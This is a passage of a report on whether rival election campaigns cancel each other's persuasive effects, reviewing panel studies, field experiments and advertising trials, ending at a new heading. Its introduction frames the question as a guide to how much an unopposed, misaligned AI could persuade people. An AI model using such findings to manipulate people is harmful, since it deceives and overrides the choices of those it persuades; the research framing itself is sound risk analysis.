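# Whether rival campaigns cancel each other out, and what an unopposed persuader could achieve

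## What persuasion research means by a null result

Persuasion research, which spans political science, economics, psychology and marketing, studies how messages change what people believe and do. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field, counts as persuasive any message whose sender may gain from a change in the receiver's behavior, which excludes bribes and force. Election campaigns are among the field's most studied cases, and researchers have often found no effect on votes that they could distinguish from zero. Such a finding is called a null result.

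One explanation of these results is that rival campaigns do persuade people, but about equally well, so their effects offset each other. Whether this is true matters for predicting how well a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could persuade people. If nobody argued the other side, the AI would be an uncontested persuader. The modest effects of election campaigns would then be a guide to its effects only if something other than opposition keeps campaign effects modest.

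### The minimal-effects tradition

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of Columbia University followed the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. They used a panel, interviewing the same 600 people seven times at monthly intervals. Jeřábek (2000), in *Panelové šetření*, illustrates the advantage of this method with invented figures. Suppose the Republicans poll 40 percent at both the start and the end of a campaign, while the Democrats rise from 35 to 45. One voter in ten may have moved, always from undecided to Democratic, but the same totals also fit a campaign in which 35 voters in every hundred moved, with the Republicans losing ten supporters and gaining ten others. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

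The Columbia team published its results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. About half of the panel had chosen a candidate by May and never wavered. Another 28 percent started undecided and then split evenly between the parties. Some 15 percent wavered and came back. Only 8 percent had switched parties by the end, 6 percent from the Democrats to the Republicans and 2 percent the other way. Mutz (2012) adds in *The Great Divide* that these few changers had paid very little attention to political media, so it is hard to credit the campaign with changing them.

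The label "minimal effects" is a little misleading, because the team concluded that campaigns rarely convert people but mostly strengthen or bring out what is already there. By the team's own classification, as Jeřábek reports it, only 16 percent of people showed no demonstrable effect from the campaign. It reinforced the existing choice of 53 percent and "activated" 14 percent, bringing out a leaning that their social background had already made likely. It converted 8 percent fully and 9 percent in part.

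According to Pooley's *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023), Lazarsfeld's research bureau at Columbia consistently held for more than a decade that mass-media campaigns seldom change minds on their own, that face-to-face persuasion does better, and that the two together might succeed. Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton also singled out the absence of counterpropaganda as a condition for success. In 1960 Joseph Klapper reviewed the research and judged that mass communication tends to strengthen opinions more than it changes them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write that this consensus dominated political science, psychology and communications for decades.

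It also attracted critics. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, point out that the Erie County findings come from one place in the years before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party. Iyengar and Simon, in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, criticize the method. Surveys in this tradition compared people who said they had seen a lot of the campaign with people who said they had seen little, and such reports are unreliable. In one set of experiments, more than half of the participants could not recall an advertisement half an hour after the researchers had shown it to them. Errors this large make any real difference between the groups harder to detect. Iyengar and Simon also object that looking for converts misses campaigns' effects on turnout, on voters' knowledge and on which issues voters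 think about. They add that most campaigns feature messages from both sides, so persuasion would be hard to detect even if it were common.

Mutz takes that last point seriously but is still struck by how little evidence of direct persuasion researchers have found. She summarizes the scholarly consensus in 2012 as being that media have at most a marginal effect on whom people vote for, except in low-profile races where name recognition can be enough. She notes that in 2008, 70 to 80 percent of partisans knew how they would vote well before the general election campaign began.

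Newer evidence comes largely from randomized trials, including 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising that two political scientists pooled. In one of the largest recent trials, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They detected no effect on turnout, knowledge or views of the candidates in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, lists the inherent difficulty of mass persuasion among the reasons why the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear.

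### Net nulls and marginal nulls

The Erie County panel and the Facebook trial both belong to the minimal-effects literature, but they measured different things.

A net effect is the change in opinion produced by all sides' messages combined. For example, a town has 1,000 voters, and if nobody campaigned, 500 would vote for Adams and 500 for Baker. Both candidates campaign, and each wins over 60 people who would otherwise have voted for the other. The count is still 500 to 500, which is a net null, even though the campaigns changed 120 people's votes. The count would also have been 500 to 500 if neither candidate had changed anyone's vote. "Cancellation" refers only to the first case, in which two real and opposite effects sum to about zero.

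A net null is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with an election that never took place. Flat opinion polls are not enough. If a factory closure was about to lower Adams's support by four points and his campaign kept it level, the polls would be flat even though the campaign had a net effect of four points. The Columbia team knew who had changed sides between May and November, but it had no second Erie County without a campaign for comparison. Scholars who say that campaigns make no net difference therefore have to estimate how the vote would have gone without them. Iyengar and Simon describe the usual estimate, which relies on the state of the economy and the popularity of the sitting president.

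A marginal effect is the change caused by one more message from one side while everything else stays the same. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 1,000 of 2,000 voters and mails each of them a leaflet for Adams, one of two candidates. All 2,000 still see everything else both candidates put out. On election day, 500 people in each group vote for Adams. This is a marginal null, meaning that people who got one side's message ended up like people who did not. The group that got no leaflet shows what would have happened without it.

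Even so, the equal counts do not prove that the leaflet did nothing. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of four percentage points in either direction, so the trial would often fail to detect a leaflet that won two extra votes per hundred readers. A null result from a larger trial would rule out smaller effects.

Either kind of null can occur without the other. In the first town the net effect was zero, but Adams would have lost 440 to 560 if he alone had stayed silent. The leaflet in the second town changed nothing, but Adams's campaign as a whole may have changed a great deal if its earlier messages had already won over everyone the leaflet could have, which researchers call saturation.

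The Facebook trial is a marginal test, but Allcott and colleagues removed both parties' advertisements at once, so opposite effects could have cancelled out for a person who had been seeing equal amounts of each. Few people were in that position. Campaigns aimed mostly at their own supporters, and the average Democrat on Facebook saw 74 more presidential advertisements for the Democratic side than for the Republican side over the six weeks. For that person, the treatment came close to removing only one party's advertisements. The researchers found no detectable effect among Democrats or among Republicans.

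Their estimates are precise by the standards of the field. They scored a vote for Donald Trump as +1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, and could rule out an average effect larger than 0.027 on that scale from removing all political advertisements. An effect of that size would need about 14 people in every 1,000 to switch from one candidate to the other, and smaller shifts can decide close elections. The researchers also could not rule out a return of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 of advertising, compared with about 6 in an earlier estimate they cite for television. This null result is therefore compatible with the advertisements having been well worth buying.

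An average can also hide people who did respond. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes research on digital platforms for tending to report one average for everyone, even though campaigns target particular groups. This criticism applies less to Allcott and colleagues, who looked separately at undecided voters, Black and Hispanic voters, and the people likely to see the most political advertising. They found no significant effect on the votes or attitudes of those likely to see the most advertising, and the effects on the other groups did not differ significantly from the effects on everyone else.

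### Persuasion rates and percentage points

Researchers report effect sizes in several units, and the same result can look negligible in one and large in another. The simplest unit is the percentage-point shift, the difference between two groups in the share of people who do something. If 44 percent vote in one group and 42 percent in the other, the shift is two points, however many people in the first group saw the message.

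The persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007, corrects for that. It is the share of people whom a message converts, out of those it reached who were not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that the message reached, and y_0 is the share who would have done it with no message.

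Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point, or ten extra voters in a treatment group of 1,000. If the mailing reached only 100 of the 1,000, and 80 of those 100 would have voted anyway, it could have persuaded only 20 people. It persuaded ten of them, so the persuasion rate is 50 percent. If the mailing had reached all 1,000 and none of them had planned to vote, the same ten extra voters would have meant a persuasion rate of 1 percent.

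Real studies show the same gap between the two measures. Between 1996 and 2000, some American towns got the Fox News channel on cable and others did not. The Republican share of the presidential vote was 56.4 percent in the towns that got it and 56.0 percent in those that did not. Since availability raised the audience by only 3.7 percent of the population, DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 11.6 percent. (They use a slightly different formula for vote shares, because a channel can also bring non-voters to the polls.) In a Virginia experiment, a free subscription to the *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points, and the persuasion rate was 20 percent. The Fox News shift is tiny beside the *Post* shift, but the persuasion rates differ by less than a factor of two. The Virginia figure is less reliable because it comes from about 1,000 people reporting their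 own votes, and most of the experiment's other measures showed no systematic effect.

The percentage-point shift decides an election. The persuasion rate better reflects what a message does to a person who sees or hears it, so it is the more natural starting point for guessing what would happen if the message reached many more people. However, the formula for the rate assumes that exposure is random and that everyone is equally persuadable, and people who choose to watch a partisan channel may differ from people who would never turn it on. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* reports that the commonly used measure does not in general equal the persuasion rate of any population, and that persuasive effects vary widely between people.

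### Attitude points and votes

Many experiments measure how far participants' average rating of a candidate or a policy moves on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than how participants vote. No fixed formula converts a change in ratings into a change in votes, so a shift of three points on the scale is not equivalent to a shift of three percentage points in the vote.

Suppose 100 voters will each choose Adams if they rate him above 50. Forty-five rate him at 20, forty-five at 80, and ten at 49. An advertisement raises every rating by three points. The ten at 49 now rate him at 52, so Adams's vote rises from 45 percent to 55. If those ten had started at 40, the same three-point increase would have gained him no votes. The number of votes gained from a change in attitude therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold, which the average rating does not show.

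Voters can also change their attitudes without changing their votes. They compare candidates, so a person can warm to Adams and still prefer Baker. They may answer the survey minutes after the message and vote weeks later, and Mutz notes that the effects of advertising appear to be short-lived when they occur. Partly for such reasons, some researchers separate evidence about attitudes from evidence about behaviour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow leave out literatures that rest mainly on self-reported attitudes. Allcott and colleagues measured both, which helped them interpret an unexpected result. When they removed only the Facebook advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own lists and other data, reported votes seemed to move slightly towards Trump. Ratings of Trump did not move, and neither did votes in state-level races. The researchers suspected chance because of this mismatch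 and because the result was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

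## The explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out

Lazarsfeld and Merton set out the cancellation explanation in a 1948 essay, "Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action". They wrote that, by and large, each American party's propaganda neutralizes the other's. They thought the vote would very probably come out the same if both parties stopped campaigning through the mass media. This claim is about the net effect of the two campaigns, so it leaves open how many votes a party would lose if it alone stopped.

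### When Lazarsfeld and Merton expected propaganda to work

The remark about parties belongs to a longer argument about when propaganda succeeds. Lazarsfeld and Merton held that it needs at least one of three conditions: monopolization, canalization or supplementation. Monopolization means that the mass media carry no counterpropaganda. Canalization means steering attitudes or habits that people already have. An advertiser can easily get someone who brushes their teeth to try another brand of toothbrush, but giving people a new attitude is much harder. Supplementation means backing up the mass media with face-to-face contact, such as local discussion groups.

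Lazarsfeld and Merton gave three examples of monopolization. In Nazi Germany, opponents of the official ideology had no access to the media, and the two believed that this helped the regime keep its hold on the population (later researchers have tested that belief). In wartime America, the government used radio to keep up morale, with some success, and almost nobody broadcast against it. The third example is Kate Smith, a popular radio entertainer. She was unmarried and earned a six-figure income, yet according to the essay millions of women pictured her as a hard-working mother who knew how to run a household on $1,500 a year. Smith had many competitors in radio advertising, but her case still counts as monopolization because none of them set out to dispute what she said.

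The examples are weak evidence for monopolization as a cause, because other conditions were present too. Most Americans already supported the war when the government urged them to, so that campaign was also a case of canalization. Lazarsfeld and Merton themselves stressed that the Nazis also relied on violence, rewards for conformity and local centers of indoctrination. None of the cases includes a comparison with a similar audience that heard the same messages along with a reply.

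Still, the essay does not fit the common view that its authors thought the media were weak. Jeřábek (2011), in *Merton and Lazarsfeld*, quotes two historians of the field, Peter Simonson and Gabriel Weimann, who argue that "limited effects" referred to the limited conditions under which propaganda works, and that its effects could be quite powerful under those conditions.

### Why the two sides might be equally persuasive

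Two campaigns can both persuade people without persuading the same number. The political scientist Larry Bartels gave a reason in 1992 to expect the numbers to be roughly equal, and he repeats it in a later chapter, *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*. Most campaigners, he writes there, make "reasonably effective use of reasonably similar resources and technologies". Both major parties choose their presidential candidates from similar pools, spend similar amounts and adopt similar strategies. Much of what they do has no visible impact because someone about equally competent is working to produce the opposite effect.

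Iyengar and Simon therefore expect visible effects only in campaigns where one candidate has a significant advantage in resources or skill. They say such an advantage is rare in presidential races.

John Zaller, another political scientist, looked for hidden effects in contests where both sides campaign. His method relies on some people taking in much more political news than others. In his basic model, a message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at rejecting those that conflict with their values. In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), Zaller extended the model to two opposing streams of messages.

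Suppose a loud campaign reaches 10 percent of the people who pay least attention to politics, 60 percent of those in the middle and 90 percent of those who pay most attention, while a quiet rival reaches 0, 20 and 80 percent of the same groups. Zaller calls the difference a reception gap. It is 10 points at the bottom, 40 in the middle and 10 at the top. If the two campaigns' messages are equally convincing, the loud campaign should make its largest net gains among people in the middle, because they often hear it and seldom hear the reply. Averaging over the whole electorate would make this gain look smaller.

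Zaller found this kind of pattern in elections to the House of Representatives, where sitting members usually campaign much more heavily than their challengers. Among voters in the challenger's party, those with a moderate knowledge of politics were the most likely to defect to the sitting member. In a 1996 chapter, "The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived", he used differences in political knowledge in this way to argue that mass communication often has very large effects. He thought researchers miss these effects because opposing messages offset each other and because surveys measure exposure badly. The chapter appeared in *Political Persuasion and Attitude Change*, a volume edited by Mutz, Sniderman and Brody, whose publisher advertised it as showing that media effects are "massive, rather than limited". In 2012, however, Mutz was struck by how little evidence of direct persuasion there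 was.

Zaller's test improves on asking people how much of the campaign they saw, but political knowledge isn't randomly assigned, so moderately informed voters may defect for other reasons, such as weaker ties to their party. His model predicts that moderately informed voters will defect most. Finding that pattern supports the model, but his estimate of the hidden effect's size depends on the model being right.

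### The arithmetic of cancellation

As an explanation of a net null, cancellation in its simplest form needs five things to be true:

1. Each side's messages have a real effect.
2. The two effects are about the same size.
3. They reach the same people.
4. They push those people in opposite directions.
5. The effects add, so that one side's messages win over as many people whether or not the other side is also campaigning.

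If they are true, the result of a contest between A and B is simple to calculate:

change in A's share of the vote = (r_A × p_A) − (r_B × p_B)

Here r_A is the share of all voters whom A's campaign reaches, and p_A is the share of those reached who switch to A as a result. The other two terms are the same quantities for B. The persuasion rate is calculated only among people who were not already convinced, so p_A is smaller than A's persuasion rate. If half of the people reached already supported A, a persuasion rate of 10 percent would give a p_A of 5 percent.

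In a hypothetical town of 10,000 voters, candidates A and B would split the vote evenly if nobody campaigned. Each campaign reaches 6,000 voters and persuades 5 percent of them, or 300 people, to switch to its side. A gains 3 points from its own campaign and loses 3 to B's, so the vote stays at 5,000 each. If B can afford to reach only 2,000 voters, it persuades 100 people while A still persuades 300, and A wins by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If B reached nobody, A would get 5,300.

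A's messages win over 300 people in every case, and only the number of people B wins back changes. Under these assumptions, removing the opposition reveals the effect a campaign already had without increasing it. But a balanced contest doesn't show how large that effect is, since 3 minus 3 and 20 minus 20 both equal zero. Even someone who fully accepts the cancellation explanation needs other evidence to say what an unopposed persuader could do.

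### What happens when the assumptions fail

A net effect of zero could mean that rival campaigns cancel each other out or that neither has any effect, so evidence that campaigns persuade anyone has to come from elsewhere. *Messages Received* (Bartels 1993) provides some by reanalyzing opinion change during the 1980 presidential campaign. Bartels attributes earlier failures to find media effects partly to weak research designs and partly to errors in survey measures. After correcting for these errors, he found several strong effects of exposure, especially to television news. The correction also made people's existing opinions look more stable. Because firmer opinions take more to move, Bartels concluded that the messages must have been about three times as distinctive as researchers had supposed. However, this was a survey analysis, and news coverage is different from a party's own campaign.

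Equal effects are harder to establish than equal budgets. In the 1980s Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued that an extra dollar does as much for a sitting member of the House as for a challenger. Gary Jacobson disagreed. He used a poll that interviewed the same voters more than once during the 1986 elections, and found that the challenger's spending had far more effect than the incumbent's on how voting intentions changed over the last six weeks. If he is right, equal spending would favor the challenger, and the effects might cancel when the incumbent spends much more. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because candidates raise and spend more when they expect a close race.

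Even campaigns with equal persuasion rates can have unequal effects. Suppose candidate A starts with 60 percent of the vote and candidate B with 40. Both campaigns reach 60 percent of voters, and each converts 10 percent of the other candidate's supporters it reaches. A gains 2.4 points, but B gains 3.6 because A has more supporters to lose. A ends up with 58.8 percent. Two campaigns with the same reach and persuasion rate would cancel exactly only if the electorate started evenly divided. Otherwise, they would pull the vote towards an even split.

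Rival messages may also go to different people. Iyengar and Simon note that Bill Clinton's advertisements did not run in California during the 1992 campaign, because George Bush had conceded the state, while viewers in closely fought states saw far more advertising. If only A campaigns in the east of a town and wins over 300 people, and only B campaigns in the west and wins over 300, the total is unchanged even though competing messages did not hold anyone's opinion steady. A researcher who counted the two halves separately would see a clear effect in both.

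Rival messages may also fail to cancel out because they arrive at different times. Persuasive impact may end almost as soon as the communication does, according to *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013). If so, an advertisement shown in September would do little to offset an equally good one shown the day before the election. Debates that eventually have two sides can also go through one-sided periods. In *Two-sided information flows* (2012), a chapter of a book first printed in 1992, Zaller writes that political communication is often one-sided, at least for a time. One of his examples is the bad publicity that the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales, brought President Reagan.

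Rival campaigns push some outcomes in the same direction. Iyengar and Simon report that people who remembered negative advertisements in the 1992 campaign were less likely to intend to vote, after researchers adjusted for interested voters' tendency to remember more advertising. If attacks from both parties discourage voting, their effects on turnout add up. Advertisements from both sides also teach viewers where the candidates stand. Campaigns can also affect the vote without answering each other's arguments. A candidate who is trusted on defense talks about defense, his opponent talks about the economy, and the result may depend on which subject voters have in mind when they choose.

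Finally, the effects of two campaigns may not add together. A's advertisement might win over 50 in every 1,000 people who hear it alone, and B's might do the same, while people who hear both decide that politicians will say anything and ignore them. The net effect would be zero, as it would if 50 people had moved each way, but nobody would have changed their mind. A panel survey could in principle tell the two situations apart by counting the people who changed their minds. In both cases, silencing B would let A gain 50 votes per 1,000. So when few people in a panel switch parties, as in Erie County, the result counts against large opposite conversions, but each campaign may still have prevented the other from converting people.

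### Voters returning to the fundamentals

Another explanation of why campaigns show no net effect gives much less of the credit to the rival campaign. In 1993 Andrew Gelman and Gary King asked why polls vary so much during American presidential campaigns when the results are so predictable. They took up the same problem in a companion chapter, *Party Competition and Media Messages*. In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis at one stage led George Bush by 17 points, but he lost by 8. Yet in 1983 the political scientist Steven Rosenstone had published a forecasting model that uses economic and political conditions and ignores polls about the candidates. It did well on presidential elections through 1980 and continued to forecast well after that.

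Gelman and King argue that people who talk to pollsters early in a campaign have not yet learned or thought much about the choice. As they learn more, they settle on the candidate an observer would have expected them to choose, given their party loyalties, their views and the state of the country. Political scientists call these the "fundamentals". On this view, campaigns do change how people intend to vote, but the candidate they end up choosing is largely fixed in advance.

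Bartels accepts that opposing effects are important, but he objects that cancellation alone doesn't explain why a candidate's standing sometimes shifts so much. If each side's efforts offset the other's week by week, the polls should stay fairly flat. The efforts could instead balance only over the whole campaign, with each side having a good month in turn. That would explain the swings in the polls, but not why the polls tend to end up close to the forecasts.

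Thomas Holbrook's study of three elections, which Bartels discusses, shows the pattern. In 1984 the candidates' standing in June was already close to the level predicted from presidential popularity, the economy and the governing party's time in office, and campaign events made little net difference. Bush began the summer of 1988 well below his predicted support and gained substantially, but in 1992 he began well above it and lost ground. Bartels infers that in 1992 almost any Clinton advertisement might have worked and almost any Bush advertisement might have failed. The two sides' effects would then have been unequal despite similar resources and skill.

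Three elections are a small sample, and the evidence on how the fundamentals come to matter is open to another interpretation. Researchers often observed that voters' opinions on issues predicted their choice of candidate better as a campaign went on. They inferred, as Bartels did from his own data, that the campaign had made those issues count for more. Gabriel Lenz pointed out in 2004 that voters might instead be choosing a candidate first and adjusting their opinions to fit. A forecast that comes within a few percentage points also leaves room for campaign effects of that size.

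The two accounts differ most over what would happen if only one side campaigned. If Bush's campaign was what held Dukakis back in 1988, Dukakis would have kept much of his lead had Bush not campaigned. If voters were going to learn about the economy and the candidates' views anyway, from the news and from one another, Bush would have closed most of the gap without campaigning. In that second case, an unopposed persuader would succeed mainly when it pushed people the way they already leaned, which is close to what Lazarsfeld and Merton meant by canalization. Both accounts can also be partly true, since voters may need to hear from both campaigns before they return to voting on the fundamentals. Past presidential elections cannot settle this, because both major parties ran full campaigns in every election Holbrook studied.

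### One message that rouses both sides

The offsetting effects described so far come from a rival's messages, but a persuader can also weaken its own effect by provoking people who dislike it. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson (2018), in *Mobilization and Counter-Mobilization*, looked for this in the 651 campaign visits that Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and their running mates made during the 2016 presidential campaign. Because polls and vote totals show only the net effect of the support and opposition a visit stirs up, the researchers counted donations of $200 or less to each candidate and, in five states, new voters registering with each party. They compared the counts within 50 miles of a visit with those for the same places on other days.

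| Visit by | Small donations to Trump | Small donations to Clinton | New Republican registrations | New Democratic registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | +20.7% | +47.7% | about +19% | about +19% |
| Clinton | +90.4% | +25.8% | +21.3% | +64.9% |

A Trump visit brought Clinton more donations than it brought him, and more than her own visits did. A Trump visit also produced about 46 new Democratic voters and 32 new Republican ones. (The draft's introduction gives larger percentage increases in registrations, 30 percent for Democrats and 28 percent for Republicans.) Donations to Trump jumped 90.4 percent after a Clinton visit, but from a low base, since Clinton received more than ten times as many small donations as he did over the period. The evidence that visits roused opponents to donate held up better across statistical models than the evidence that they roused supporters.

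The formula needs another term to allow for this. If q_A is the share of people reached whom A's own messages drive towards B, then A's campaign changes its share of the vote by r_A × (p_A − q_A), before counting the effect of B's campaign. A campaign that reached 60 percent of voters, won over 5 percent of those it reached and repelled 3 percent would gain 1.2 points instead of 3. If it repelled as many as it won over, it would gain nothing, even if no opponent campaigned.

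However, Heersink and colleagues measured donations and registrations, and they consider the effects too small to have changed the election's outcome. They did not show that the visits changed anyone's mind about the candidates. Both candidates also had opponents in 2016. Local Democrats may have used a Trump visit to ask for money and sign up voters, in which case Trump's opponents produced part of the response. People who gave to Clinton after seeing Trump on the local news could do so only because she was running a campaign too.

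## Why cancellation does not explain null results in randomized trials

Cancellation can explain why two rival campaigns have no net effect on an election, but not why a randomized trial of one side's leaflet finds no effect. The other side campaigns to everyone in the trial, including the people who get no leaflet.

Suppose 2,000 voters would split evenly between Adams and Baker if nobody campaigned, and Baker's advertisements win over 50 in every 1,000. Adams mails a leaflet to a random half of the voters, and it wins over 50 of those 1,000. Adams then gets 450 votes in the group without the leaflet and 500 in the group with it. The gap of five percentage points is the leaflet's full effect, although someone who looked only at the second group would see an even split and might conclude that neither campaign had done anything. If Baker's advertisements had won over 100 in every 1,000, Adams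 would have received 400 and 450 votes, and the gap would still have been five points.

Kalla and Broockman (2017) use this argument in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* against the idea that campaign effects are real but cancel out. To hide the leaflet's effect, Baker would have to send extra replies only to the people who received it, and he does not know who they are. Trials that randomize whole areas are slightly less secure. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized online advertisements by precinct, a small voting district, and found a small, fairly precisely estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote. A rival could have hidden a larger effect only by noticing the advertisements and answering them precinct by precinct, which seems unlikely.

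A null result for an additional message therefore needs another explanation. People may not have noticed the message, may already have held firm opinions, or may have rejected it out of party loyalty. Earlier messages may already have saturated the audience, or the message may have repelled as many people as it won over.

An opponent can still contribute to some of these causes. The five-point gap above depends on the two effects adding up. If hearing both sides makes voters ignore both, Adams's leaflet will fail in a trial where everyone has heard Baker, even though it would have worked on people who hadn't. So a null result rules out simple cancellation, but it doesn't show that the leaflet would have failed without Baker.

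### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by real American campaigns, and added nine of their own. Their main result is that in general elections, campaign contact within two months of election day had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points in the earlier studies (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). They estimate that such a contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. Most of the precision comes from a single mail experiment, whose own interval ran from −0.48 to 0.50, so the average is a better guide to mail than to television or canvassing.

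The evidence on face-to-face contact was especially thin, although researchers had most reason to expect an effect there. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran experiments with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation, during elections in 2015 and 2016. The organization first recruited voters for an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors. Everyone who answered heard the same opening, and then one group heard the case for a candidate while the other heard a placebo message. A later survey compared the people who had answered the door in each group.

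Experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of about one point. The average across all late-campaign studies of personal contact is 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Inattention is unlikely to explain these results, because canvassers made their case in person on the doorstep. Bad canvassing is also unlikely to explain them, because the organization that ran the 2016 experiments had moved support by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary the year before.

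Kalla and Broockman found two kinds of exception, one of which is early contact. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points when measured soon afterwards. Near election day, the effect on the same voters was −0.2 points. Canvassing in the final weeks had an effect of −0.8 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Mail in state legislative races and television advertising for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, followed the same pattern. Perry's advertisements raised his support by about five points, but the gain disappeared within a week. Across all the early tests in the earlier studies, the average immediate effect was 2.13 points, but the confidence interval just included zero.

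The other exception involves unusual candidates and campaigns that put great effort into finding persuadable voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to identify those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. A mailing that told them so moved their votes by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers appeared to increase support for his opponent among Black voters and reduce it among white voters, so Working America dropped many white voters from its lists.

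The North Carolina trial did find opposite effects, but they came from one message reaching two groups and did not require any action by the governor's own campaign. Kalla and Broockman warn that exceptions like this one could be statistical flukes. If they are real, targeting can work well. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, their summary for campaigners, credits targeting with 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race.

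Campaigns did better where the ballot gave voters no party label to follow. The average effect was 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0) on ballot measures, where people vote on a proposal, and 4.5 points (interval −1.4 to 10.4) in primaries, where a party's voters choose its nominee. Nearly all of these elections were competitive, and Kalla and Broockman infer that competition alone does not eliminate campaign effects. However, they counted an election as competitive if an observer would have been unsure who would win. A close race over a ballot measure can involve far fewer messages than a presidential race, so this comparison does not show that heavy counter-persuasion leaves a campaign's effect intact.

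They also argue against saturation, pointing out that the vast majority of voters in the canvassed elections had received no other persuasive visit at home. This rules out an excess of canvassers but not of information, since a voter who had never met a canvasser could have heard the same arguments on television for months. In this report's terms, their own explanation of the late null results combines saturation with partisan loyalty. They argue that by election day voters have already absorbed all the arguments they care to retain, mostly from the media, and that party labels settle most of what is left.

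The trials mostly tested one extra contact. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small for such trials to detect could together decide elections. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a whole campaign. They randomized an eight-month, $8.9 million program of social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely fought states. The program had no detectable average effect on turnout, though its effect varied with voters' modelled support for Trump. Because this result concerns turnout rather than vote choice, it provides little evidence about how many people changed their minds.

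### Advertisements in different contexts

Field trials vary in both methods and settings, which makes it hard to tell why one finds an effect and another does not. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), avoided this problem by repeating nearly the same experiment for 29 weeks between March and November 2016. They tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements in 59 experimental comparisons on 34,000 people. In most weeks they randomly assigned each participant to watch one of two campaign advertisements, both of them, or an advertisement for car insurance. The two campaign advertisements sometimes opposed each other and sometimes supported each other.

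On average, an advertisement moved the rating of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted, a small but statistically significant effect. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so it could be due to chance. Here too, inattention explains little, since *Errata*, a list of corrections to the article, reports that 91 to 96 percent of viewers said they had seen a campaign advertisement, compared with 2 to 4 percent of those who saw the placebo.

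If opponents' messages greatly weakened an advertisement, it should do worse in battleground states, where both sides campaign hardest. The average effect on candidate ratings was only 0.008 points lower in battleground states than elsewhere, on the five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was 1.7 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.0. That difference is more than twice the average effect and is in the direction expected if competition or saturation weakened advertising, but it is too uncertain to establish either. Even a precise estimate could not separate the two causes, because battleground voters see more messages from both candidates.

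The timing of advertisements made little clear difference to their effects. Advertisements moved ratings by 0.123 points more in the general election than in the primaries. Kalla and Broockman's results would suggest the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one of four analyses, effects on the vote shrank by about 0.9 points a month as the election approached. But when Coppock and colleagues showed the same advertisements in different weeks, they found no significant change in the effects.

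These results count against one version of the cancellation idea, in which a small average effect hides large opposite effects on different kinds of people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees. Three of the four statistical tests failed to reject the hypothesis that the effects were all the same, but the fourth, on candidate ratings within groups of viewers, clearly rejected it. *Errata* corrects the p-value for one of the other three, on voting intentions, from 0.96 to 0.0961. The corrected result still does not reach the usual threshold for significance, but it is much less consistent with uniform effects than the published figure was.

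Campaigns' own tests also found small but meaningful differences in how well advertisements worked. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, analyzed one platform's complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Because the archive was complete, selective publication of successes could not skew the results.

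Survey experiments like these measure opinions soon after people have watched an advertisement, away from the rest of the election. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that studies which isolate one element of a campaign in this way probably overstate its effect in the field, partly because they do not fully activate voters' party loyalties. However, Coppock told The New Daily (2020) that his team had not analyzed the influence of an entire advertising campaign, and that effects this small could still decide a close election.

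### Why firm opinions move so little

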